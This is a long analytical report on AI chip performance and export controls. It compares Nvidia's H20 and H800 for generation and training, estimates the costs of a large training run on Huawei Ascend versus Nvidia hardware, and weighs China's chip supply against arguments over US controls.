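AI companies spend a small part of their computing budgets on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that these runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and puts the share at 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax. These shares exclude the compute used to serve users. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving. If Anthropic's final runs took a similar share of its research compute to the other three companies', they made up 6 to 14 per cent of its combined spending on research and serving. These figures don't show how much of the research compute went to reinforcement learning.

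Generation usually takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. In *History Rhymes*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained 32-billion-parameter models with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Generation took 91 per cent of the time for mathematics and 84 per cent for code, and over 95 per cent when the limit was 32,000 tokens or more. *SortedRL* (2026) gives a lower figure, 70 per cent of the compute at 16,000 tokens.

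The share falls further for agents, which act over many turns and wait for other software to respond. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on programming tasks. Generation took 54 per cent of each step, the training update 23 per cent, and setting up the software environments 15 per cent.

### Why generation depends on memory bandwidth

A model answers a request in two phases. During prefill it reads the prompt, and because it can process all the prompt's tokens together, arithmetic speed sets the pace, as in training. During decoding it writes the answer one token at a time, rereading the weights for each, so memory bandwidth sets the pace. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B takes up 61 gigabytes. An H20 can read that much about 66 times a second and an H800 about 55 times, so a single user of one chip could get at most 66 or 55 tokens a second. (Software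 can raise this by guessing several tokens ahead and having the model check them all in one pass.)

Chips normally serve many users at once, reading each weight once and using it for all of them. With 16-bit weights, each user adds one operation per byte read. The H20 can do 37 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so in theory it can serve 37 users as quickly as one before its weak arithmetic starts to slow it down. The H800's limit is 295 users.

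Long conversations shift the bottleneck back towards memory, because the chips must read a separate key-value cache for each user, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token. Zhao and colleagues put this cache at 516 kilobytes per token for the largest Llama 3 model, so 100,000 tokens of context add about 52 gigabytes to read for each new token. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the cache to 70 kilobytes per token. However, its 128 attention heads all work on the same compressed data. Based on the model's dimensions, this requires about 240 operations per byte, far more than an H20 can perform in the time it takes to read a byte. The H20 is therefore less suited to long conversations with DeepSeek's models than its memory bandwidth suggests.

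The H20 also has more memory than the H800, 96 gigabytes against 80. At one byte per parameter, V3's weights need 671 gigabytes. A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes, enough for the weights and the caches of many users. A server with eight H800s has only 640, so running V3 takes a second server, and some traffic has to cross the slower network between the two.

### Measured comparisons of the H20 and the H800

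Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL-Hex*, compared the two chips in reinforcement learning on mathematics, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They assumed rental prices of $1.85 an hour for the H20 and $5.28 for the H800. Generating a token cost 2.72 times less on the H20, while training on a token cost 3.12 times less on the H800. After allowing for the prices, an H20 generated text at about 95 per cent of the H800's speed but trained at only a ninth of it. (The published costs are around a cent per token, which must be an error in the units, but this doesn't affect the ratios.)

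Gao and colleagues found a larger gap in generation. They compared six H20s with two H800s of about the same total cost, using an eight-billion-parameter model. In mathematics, where the model writes long answers over a few turns, the H20s took 49 to 79 per cent as long as the H800s. In a game with many turns, where the model had to keep reading a growing history, the H800s took as little as 53 per cent as long as the H20s. The table gives these results per chip, assuming that output grows in proportion to the number of chips.

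| Basis of comparison | H20s needed to match one H800 |
|---|---|
| Peak memory bandwidth | 0.8 |
| Generation, mathematics (Yan and colleagues) | 1.05 |
| Generation, mathematics (Gao and colleagues) | 1.5–2.4 |
| Generation, game with many turns (Gao and colleagues) | Up to 5.7 |
| Peak arithmetic | 6.7 |
| Training update (Yan and colleagues) | 8.9 |

At these rental prices, H20s are cheaper when fewer than about 2.9 of them can do the work of one H800. This is true for mathematics but not for the game or the training update. All the measurements come from small models on small groups of chips, so they are weaker evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

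A developer who can get both H20s and H800s does best by mixing them. Yan and colleagues generated answers on 24 H20s and trained on 24 H800s. This setup was 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as clusters of the same cost with only H20s or only H800s.

### How fast DeepSeek-V3 could write

When a model is spread over many servers, the links between them also limit its speed. Zhao and colleagues calculated this limit for V3, assuming that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, each from a different conversation. Every token's vector has about 7,000 values and goes to nine experts, eight chosen by the router and one shared. The values go out at one byte each and the results come back at two. Over a 400-gigabit network card, which carries 50 gigabytes per second, one exchange takes

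**(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 GB/s = 120.96 microseconds**

As in training, the software alternates between two microbatches, so each layer takes at least two exchanges, or 241.92 microseconds. Each token must pass through V3's 61 layers, which takes at least 14.76 milliseconds, so no user can get more than about 67 tokens a second. The links in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 carry 900 gigabytes per second each way, which cuts the exchange to 6.72 microseconds and the minimum time per token to 0.82 milliseconds. The next table adds two cases calculated with the same formula.

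| Links | Bandwidth each way (GB/s) | Time per exchange (µs) | Time per token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400-gigabit network, at the speed DeepSeek expects in practice | 40 | 151 | 18.4 | 54 |
| 400-gigabit network, at its rated speed | 50 | 121 | 14.76 | 67 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 350–400 | 15–17 | 1.8–2.1 | 470–540 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 900 | 6.7 | 0.82 | 1,200 |

These are best cases because the calculation assumes that the links run at full speed, messages start without delay, tokens spread evenly over the chips, and computing never takes longer than communicating. Zhao and colleagues note that attention usually takes up most of the time with the longer texts common in practice.

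The paper also calls the figure of 1,200 purely theoretical, and at least one of its assumptions can't be met. An NVL72 has 72 chips for the 257 experts in each layer, so each chip would have to store three or four. Reading those experts' weights at 8 terabytes per second would take about 20 microseconds, three times as long as the exchange. With links this fast, memory bandwidth becomes the bottleneck again. The same probably applies to CloudMatrix 384, whose chips have less than half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's.

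The limit of 67 tokens a second comes from the network cards, not the H800's slower NVLink, so H100s and H20s with the same cards would have it too. The NVL72 and CloudMatrix 384 differ in that their fast links connect many more than eight chips.

### Speed for one user and total output

Adding chips lets a developer serve more users much more easily than it speeds up each user's answer. A model can't write the next token until it has finished the last one, so running a second copy of the model on more chips helps only other users. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the time a seven-billion-parameter model took to write a fixed set of answers soon stopped falling as more chips were added. Tensor parallelism does make each answer faster, because several chips read parts of the weights at once, but it works only among chips joined by fast links.

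Operators can also trade total output against speed per user on the same hardware. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes tests of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin NVL72 by MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or about 32 per user. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second, but total output fell to 804 a second.

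Raising the speed each user gets can sharply reduce a chip's total output long before that extreme. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists the output of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Nvidia's B200, which normally comes in eight-chip servers. Each B200 produces 255 tokens a second when each user gets 75, but only 117 when each user gets 100, so a third more speed per user cuts output by more than half. On the newer B300, which has more memory, output falls only from 247 to 193, though the B300 ran different software.

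Using more chips works well for increasing total output. In September 2026, a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X chips came first in the DeepSeek-R1 category of MLPerf, MLCommons' standard test, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia had entered GB200 and GB300 systems with 288 GPUs.

### Rack-scale systems against eight-chip servers

The 2026 measurements confirm that large mixture-of-experts models benefit from fast links among many chips. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tested V4-Pro on both kinds of system in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. Soon after the model's release, GB200 NVL72 racks performed up to five times better than B200 servers when each user was served at low speed. The GB200's GPU has only about a tenth more peak arithmetic than the B200, which explains very little of the gap. Some of it may come from software, because the rack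 used separate chips for prefill and decoding. By early June, the GB300 version of the rack led at every speed they analysed.

Shan and colleagues give two reasons. The rack keeps all the expert traffic on NVLink, whereas eight-chip servers have to send much of it over InfiniBand. Spreading the experts over more chips also means each chip reads fewer weights and uses them for more tokens at a time.

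*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), an earlier round of these tests, included the H100. According to a summary on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, NVL72 racks reached up to about 100 times the H100's throughput at high speeds per user. Such a ratio reflects the chosen speed more than a general difference between the chips, because an older system's output falls towards zero as it nears the fastest speed it can offer. The summary also says the rack's advantage shrinks at very high speeds, where batches are so small that the work fits on eight chips.

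Software also changes these results quickly. Shan and colleagues report that V4-Pro's throughput on AMD's MI355X rose more than a hundredfold in the month after its release, and that the B200's output per megawatt rose by about 70 per cent in six weeks. A buyer of weaker chips can hope for similar gains, as the Shenzhen team showed by post-training V4-Pro on Ascend chips. MiniMax claims that its M4 model produces as many tokens per chip on Huawei's Ascend 950DT as rival models do on the GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*), but this is weak evidence about the chips because the models differ.

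### Generating samples on scattered machines

Chips need fast links only to the other chips that hold the same copy of a model. Different copies can write answers for reinforcement learning without exchanging any data, so a developer can place them in different buildings or cities. They send back finished answers, which are small, and receive new weights after each training update. Zhong and colleagues generated answers on H20s in one data centre and trained on H800s in another. Sending the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model took less than 2 per cent of the time in each step, and the arrangement did up to 1.33 times as much work for the same money.

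This makes it much easier to combine weak chips than in pre-training. The chips don't have to be alike. *HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that spreads reinforcement learning over mixed, mid-range and older GPUs. A breakdown in pre-training can stop tens of thousands of H20s, but here it loses only the unfinished answers on one group of chips. Gao and colleagues' system ran for a week on more than 3,000 GPUs, training a mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Serving users is just as easy to divide, since each copy of the model can answer its own users.

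The speed of each answer still matters because reinforcement learning steps run one after another. At 67 tokens a second, an answer of 32,000 tokens takes eight minutes. If every step waited for one such answer, 1,000 steps would take five and a half days, compared with less than two at 200 tokens a second. Extra copies of the model would not shorten the wait. Waiting also leaves chips idle. In one of He, Li and colleagues' runs, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76 per cent of the generation stage.

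Developers can avoid most of this waiting by starting the next update before the slowest answers arrive. The model learns partly from answers that an older version of it wrote. A delay of one step does little harm, but He, Li and colleagues warn that much longer delays make the model train heavily on outdated signals. The training update still needs a well-connected cluster with fast arithmetic, but that cluster can be smaller if other chips generate the answers.

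### What an arithmetic limit misses

An H20 has 15 per cent of an H800's TPP, the export rules' measure of arithmetic performance. That ratio is a fair guide to how the chips compare in pre-training, though if anything it overstates the H20's performance. In tests of generating long answers to mathematics problems, the H20 reached between 40 and 95 per cent of the H800's performance. The 2023 rules therefore cut the pre-training capacity of the chips Nvidia could sell to China far more than their capacity for serving or for generating answers in reinforcement learning.

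TPP also doesn't measure memory, so the H100 and H200, for example, which differ only in memory, have the same TPP. IFP, which published *The H20 Problem*, notes that the H200 is better at serving. The bandwidth criteria that US officials added in 2025 and 2026 partly address this.

In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that rates chips by memory and links as well as arithmetic. Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the industry's total capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. Measuring arithmetic alone would have missed more than half of the growth in capacity.

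A limit on memory bandwidth would also leave gaps. Prefill still depends on arithmetic, and agents take in far more tokens than they generate. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, many-turn agent sessions now make up most serving traffic, although more than 95 per cent of the input tokens in its benchmark are already cached and need no new prefill. The number of chips that share fast links also matters, but no limit on a single chip's specifications can capture it because it is a property of the rack or supernode.

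## Power, money and the supply of chips

Weaker chips can do the same training run as better ones if the buyer can get enough of them and pay for the hardware and power. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days illustrates the cost. It is about 30 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training and nine times that of Huawei's Pangu Ultra, the largest Ascend run of known size.

### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days

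A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster must do 1.16 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP/s. At 35 per cent utilisation, which DeepSeek and Meta achieved, it needs a peak of 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. For the Ascend 910C, the table uses the 30 per cent utilisation that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, which raises the required peak to 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit peak (teraFLOP/s) | Utilisation | Chips needed | Chips per GB200 GPU |
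|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU in the GB200 | 2,500 | 35% | 13,200 | 1 |
| Nvidia H100 or H800 | 989 | 35% | 33,400 | 2.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 30% | 49,500 | 3.7 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 35% | 223,000 | 17 |

These counts assume that utilisation does not fall as the cluster grows and that no time is lost to failures. Both assumptions favour the H20 most. The counts also assume 16-bit arithmetic, although training in 8-bit would favour the Nvidia chips.

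Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, is more pessimistic about Ascend and estimates that one GPU in Nvidia's GB300 trains as fast as eight to ten 910Cs. Much of the difference comes from Cunningham's assumption that failures, restarts and communication delays let a large cluster of Chinese chips make progress only 40 to 75 per cent of the time. Under that assumption, the Ascend cluster would need 66,000 to 124,000 chips instead of 49,500.

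Chinese companies already have clusters of about the right size. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without going back to an earlier checkpoint. Cunningham estimates that the run used 10²⁵ FLOP and took about 33 days, and infers from Meituan's remarks about memory that the chips were Ascend 910Bs or something similar. Nobody outside Meituan has confirmed the account, but the figures are consistent with one another.

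### The bill for power and hardware

*Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* (Tom's Hardware) puts the power draw of a 384-chip CloudMatrix system at 559 kilowatts and that of a 72-GPU GB200 rack at 145 kilowatts. The run would need 129 CloudMatrix systems, which would draw 72 megawatts, or 184 GB200 racks, which would draw 27 megawatts. The H20 cluster would use the most power, since its chips alone could draw 89 megawatts at 400 watts each.

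Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* provides a check on the Ascend figure. It describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that is probably filled with 910Cs and that ByteDance may own and use. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and other evidence that the site's computing equipment draws 221 megawatts and has the peak arithmetic performance of 123,000 H100s, or 123,000 H100-equivalents. The 49,500 910Cs come to about 39,000 H100-equivalents, so they would take up about a third of the site and draw about 70 megawatts.

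Over 100 days, the Ascend cluster would use 173,000 megawatt-hours and the GB200 cluster 64,000. Tom's Hardware reported a price of $56 per megawatt-hour for some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, the electricity would cost $9.7 million and $3.6 million respectively. Cooling would add to both bills.

Hardware costs far more. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* prices a CloudMatrix 384 at about $8 million. It also estimates that a 400-megawatt data centre costs $2.4 billion to build in China ($6 million per megawatt) and $4 billion in the United States ($10 million per megawatt). For Nvidia's GPU, the table uses $40,000, Epoch AI's figure for the similar B300. The table applies Chinese building and power prices to both clusters, so only the hardware differs.

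| Cost | Ascend 910C | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for 100 days | $10 million | $4 million |
| Accelerators or complete systems | $1,030 million | $530 million |
| Building | $430 million | $160 million |

The Ascend cluster costs about twice as much as the Nvidia one, and both totals are probably too low. The Nvidia figure covers the GPUs but not the rest of the rack, and Epoch AI's estimate of $8.4 billion for the whole VNET site implies $2.7 billion for the third of it that the run would occupy. The owner keeps the equipment after the run. If the chips last four years, a 100-day run uses up about 7 per cent of their purchase price, or $70 million for the Ascend systems. Electricity is then only about an eighth of the combined cost of chips and power.

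Nvidia's slower chips carry a similar penalty. The run would cost about $420 million on H800s and $990 million on H20s, at the rental prices Yan and colleagues assumed in their comparison of the two chips.

A well-funded developer can afford these sums. According to Cunningham's article, Moonshot AI, a start-up, raised $3.5 billion in a single funding round in 2026. Engineering time and delay may be harder to accept than the direct cost, but neither prevents the training run.

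No developer has published the compute of the largest training run of 2026, but the largest data centre gives a rough upper limit for a run at a single site. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Huawei site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million. At 35 per cent utilisation, Colossus 2 could do 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That run would need 460,000 GB200 GPUs, 0.9 gigawatts and $19 billion of chips, or 1.7 million 910Cs, 2.5 gigawatts and $36 billion of systems. A state or a very large company might find the money and the power, but Huawei does not make that many chips in a year.

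### China's electricity

Developers of large data centres in the United States often struggle to get enough power. Patel and colleagues argue that China has plenty of power but too few chips. By their account, it has added generating capacity since 2011 equal to that of the entire American grid. A chip's poor energy efficiency therefore matters less to a Chinese buyer.

Government policy also makes power cheaper. A national programme called Eastern Data, Western Compute moves energy-hungry computing to western regions where electricity is cheap. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects under the programme, and DeepSeek's planned site there would draw about a gigawatt. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several provinces had begun to cut power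 bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. For the 10²⁶ run, that would save about $5 million, a tiny fraction of the hardware's price. The subsidy matters more to companies that serve users on domestic chips year-round.

The power penalty for generating tokens is also shrinking. Cunningham estimates that the newer Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, and about a third as much as the 910C.

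### How many Ascend chips Huawei can make

A buyer can put any number of chips into a cluster, up to the available supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also slower, so its estimated 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent using the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

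On paper, Huawei's 2026 output could fill about 22 clusters for the 10²⁶ run, but only two-thirds of one cluster for the Colossus-sized run. Half of the chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for processing prompts and built with slow memory.

3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives a JP Morgan forecast that counts dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, rather than finished chips. The bank expected Huawei to get 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese factories in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. Each is about 700 square millimetres, and a finished 910C needs two. The 950 uses two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres each. The 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would therefore take as much silicon as 1.2 million of JP Morgan's dies, nearly 50% more than the bank forecast for 2026. Epoch AI notes that its total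 matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship, but Huawei's own expectation isn't an independent measurement.

Huawei's statements about deployment fit either view. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that by September 2026 Huawei had installed more than 1,000 supernodes of 910Cs, up from 300 a year earlier. If each supernode has 384 chips, that is more than 384,000 chips.

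All the sources agree that Huawei sells all the AI chips it makes. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the chip was sold out and that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. In September Huawei held back a global launch of its AI chips because demand at home exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Only days earlier, The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, had described the company as exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. Xu, who gave Huawei's keynote in 2025, has since said that Ascend output falls far short of domestic demand and has urged suppliers to produce more, faster.

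Prices have risen accordingly. Huxiu cites a Reuters report that quoted prices for the 950DT had risen by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to over 250,000 yuan (roughly $35,000). The Straits Times reports an increase of 60 per cent. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000. Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT at that price, and about six times as much at $35,000.

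### Memory and yield

Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main limit on Huawei's output. HBM consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor, and almost all of it comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by the time American controls on HBM took effect around the start of 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that this was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026.

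Its estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei has been stretching the supply.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use HBM made in China, mostly by CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone into the amount of usable HBM and the computing power per gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028 the memory gap narrows to 11 times as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's chips improve faster and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows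 to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026 with the stockpile. These forecasts depend heavily on how quickly CXMT expands and on whether Huawei finds ways to use less HBM, as it did with the 950PR.

Yield is the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random over a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many dies at once,

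**yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)**

so large dies suffer disproportionately. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of 12 per cent. The formula gives 18 per cent for the 910C's dies of about 665 square millimetres and 35 per cent for the 950's. By shrinking the dies, Huawei would roughly double the working silicon from each wafer, which may be why the newer chip has less arithmetic than the older one.

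The sources disagree about whether the factories are also a bottleneck. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, would have an advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and would no longer limit Huawei's production. The yield formula supports this, since at 50 good dies per wafer, all the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need only about 43,000 wafers, less than a month's output. But Huxiu reports that Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, said in September that China's advanced chip manufacturing could not keep up with fast-growing demand. The true yield may be much lower than 50 dies per wafer, and other customers want the same wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* points out that SMIC could meet Cambricon's target only by taking capacity from another customer.

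### Nvidia's sales to China

Legal imports have added little since early 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before the licence requirement of April 2025. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the following quarter.

The H200 made up for little of this. American officials approved sales of up to 100,000 to each Chinese buyer, but iFeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each by August. In the quarter to July, these sales accounted for less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion of data-centre revenue. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips before it stopped shipping them. If each chip sold for $20,000 to $40,000, Nvidia sold China at most 165,000 over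 the two quarters. Their combined peak arithmetic throughput is less than a fifth of that of Huawei's output for the year. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter includes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

These low numbers are partly due to American rules. Nvidia said in its report for the July quarter that it would be hard to offer a competitive product that both governments would approve, so Beijing is also keeping the chips out.

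### Chinese and American totals

ChinaTalk added up every source of compute open to Chinese companies.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Compute rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
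| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, inferred from what Chinese models need for training and serving, was also about 2.8 million. Chinese companies could therefore use roughly a seventh of the world total of about 20 million.

Other estimates of China's share look lower because they leave out some of its compute. *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 10 per cent of AI compute has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. It counts chips by location, which excludes compute rented abroad, and ChinaTalk's figure without rented compute is similar, at 9 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but it counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) warn that data on verified Chinese systems are a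 lower bound because so much of the country's computing is undisclosed.

The unit of measurement matters at least as much. ChinaTalk counts the 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100s because it compares the chips by arithmetic performance. By memory bandwidth, they would equal 1.8 million H100s. China is therefore much better supplied for generating text than the totals suggest.

The gap is also large at single sites. The VNET data centre's 123,000 H100-equivalents would have been a world record in September 2024, when Colossus 1 reached 100,000, but not in February 2025, when Colossus 1 had grown to 200,000. Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. By this measure, Chinese sites built with Ascend chips are about two years behind.

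### Do the controls limit compute or speed up substitutes?

Supporters of the controls can accept that a Chinese developer can assemble enough chips for a 10²⁶ run. In their view, the controls work by limiting China's total compute. A developer also needs compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users, and a country with a tenth of the world's chips can do less of all of these, however much compute it devotes to one run. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors in 2026 that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, a third of what the 10²⁶ run would take.

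The best evidence for this view is the size of the production gap. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that three million H200s, if exported in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's output, about a million H100-equivalents a year, supports this. The Council's claim that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei at less than half of Nvidia's output is harder to defend. It roughly fits the case in which Huawei has only Chinese HBM, but if Huawei's actual output in 2026 is nearly 4 per cent of Nvidia's, a hundredfold increase would take it far above half.

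Critics reply that the controls have given Huawei a market. Nvidia warned investors in August 2026 that its exclusion from China's data centres was helping competitors win customers and developers. Xu said Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China as far as Huawei could measure, but he gave no figures. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) also describes Huawei and other Chinese companies as overtaking Nvidia there.

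Software is the critics' strongest evidence. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek, with technical help from Huawei, published code that lets developers use one Python interface for both Nvidia and Ascend chips. Companies with ample Nvidia supplies would have had little reason to write this code, and it will still be useful if the controls end. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which Chinese developers find faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and more developers switch.

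IFP answers that selling more Nvidia chips would not slow Huawei much, because Beijing would create demand for domestic chips anyway, for instance by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. Beijing's reluctance over the H200 is consistent with that view.

In the short run, the shortage weakens the critics' case. Huawei can't fill the orders it has, so losing Nvidia as a competitor raises its prices but not its output, which depends on memory and manufacturing. American controls also restrict both of those, and they probably reduce China's total output by more than the limits on finished chips increase it. The critics have a better case over a longer period, because high prices and guaranteed customers help pay for new factories. Cunningham's article reports that CXMT's shares rose nearly 500 per cent on their first day of trading and that ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply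 agreement with it. Epoch AI calculates that in an optimistic case Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be more than ten times what Huawei makes now, but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Why close model rankings do not settle it

Chinese models are close to the best American ones on many tests. On Arena, a site where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the leading American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese model scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). A 39-point difference means that users prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. A model's quality is weak evidence of which chips its developer could buy, so such results do not prove that the controls have failed, though people often cite them as proof.

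One reason is that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute a developer needs to match a rival's earlier model. Developers also learn from published work, so followers can skip many of the leaders' failed experiments. Cunningham estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which some Western commentators consider a frontier model, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though Moonshot has not said how much text it used. When a design needs so little compute, a chip shortage is less visible in the final model.

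Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, has a similar effect. The stronger model's developer has already done the computation needed to produce good answers, and the imitator needs only enough to learn from them. When DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, it showed that a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba did better on reasoning tests after fine-tuning on R1's answers than after large-scale reinforcement learning by DeepSeek. To the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models in this way, their results depend partly on American chips. Distillation also works best for catching up, so a small gap between two developers doesn't show that the one behind could have taken the lead.

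Rented compute is the largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate, and it includes recent Nvidia chips barred from sale to China. Because of latency, ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented compute for large training runs. That seems mistaken for a run inside one data centre, where the heavy traffic stays on site and the distance to the developer hardly matters. Chinese rules on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. Training a model in Malaysia on such chips would reveal a gap in the controls on remote access, but it would not test whether sub-threshold or domestic chips are good enough.

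The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mainly to run the finished models. Some of those Nvidia chips arrived before the current rules banned them, so the laboratories' 2026 models depend partly on what export policy allowed in 2023.

Rankings also don't measure the activities that a shortage of total compute would harm most. A company can give its best chips to one model and reach a high score while turning away users, running fewer experiments or charging more. *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Lower prices and a different market explain part of that gap, so revenue doesn't isolate the effect of the controls either.
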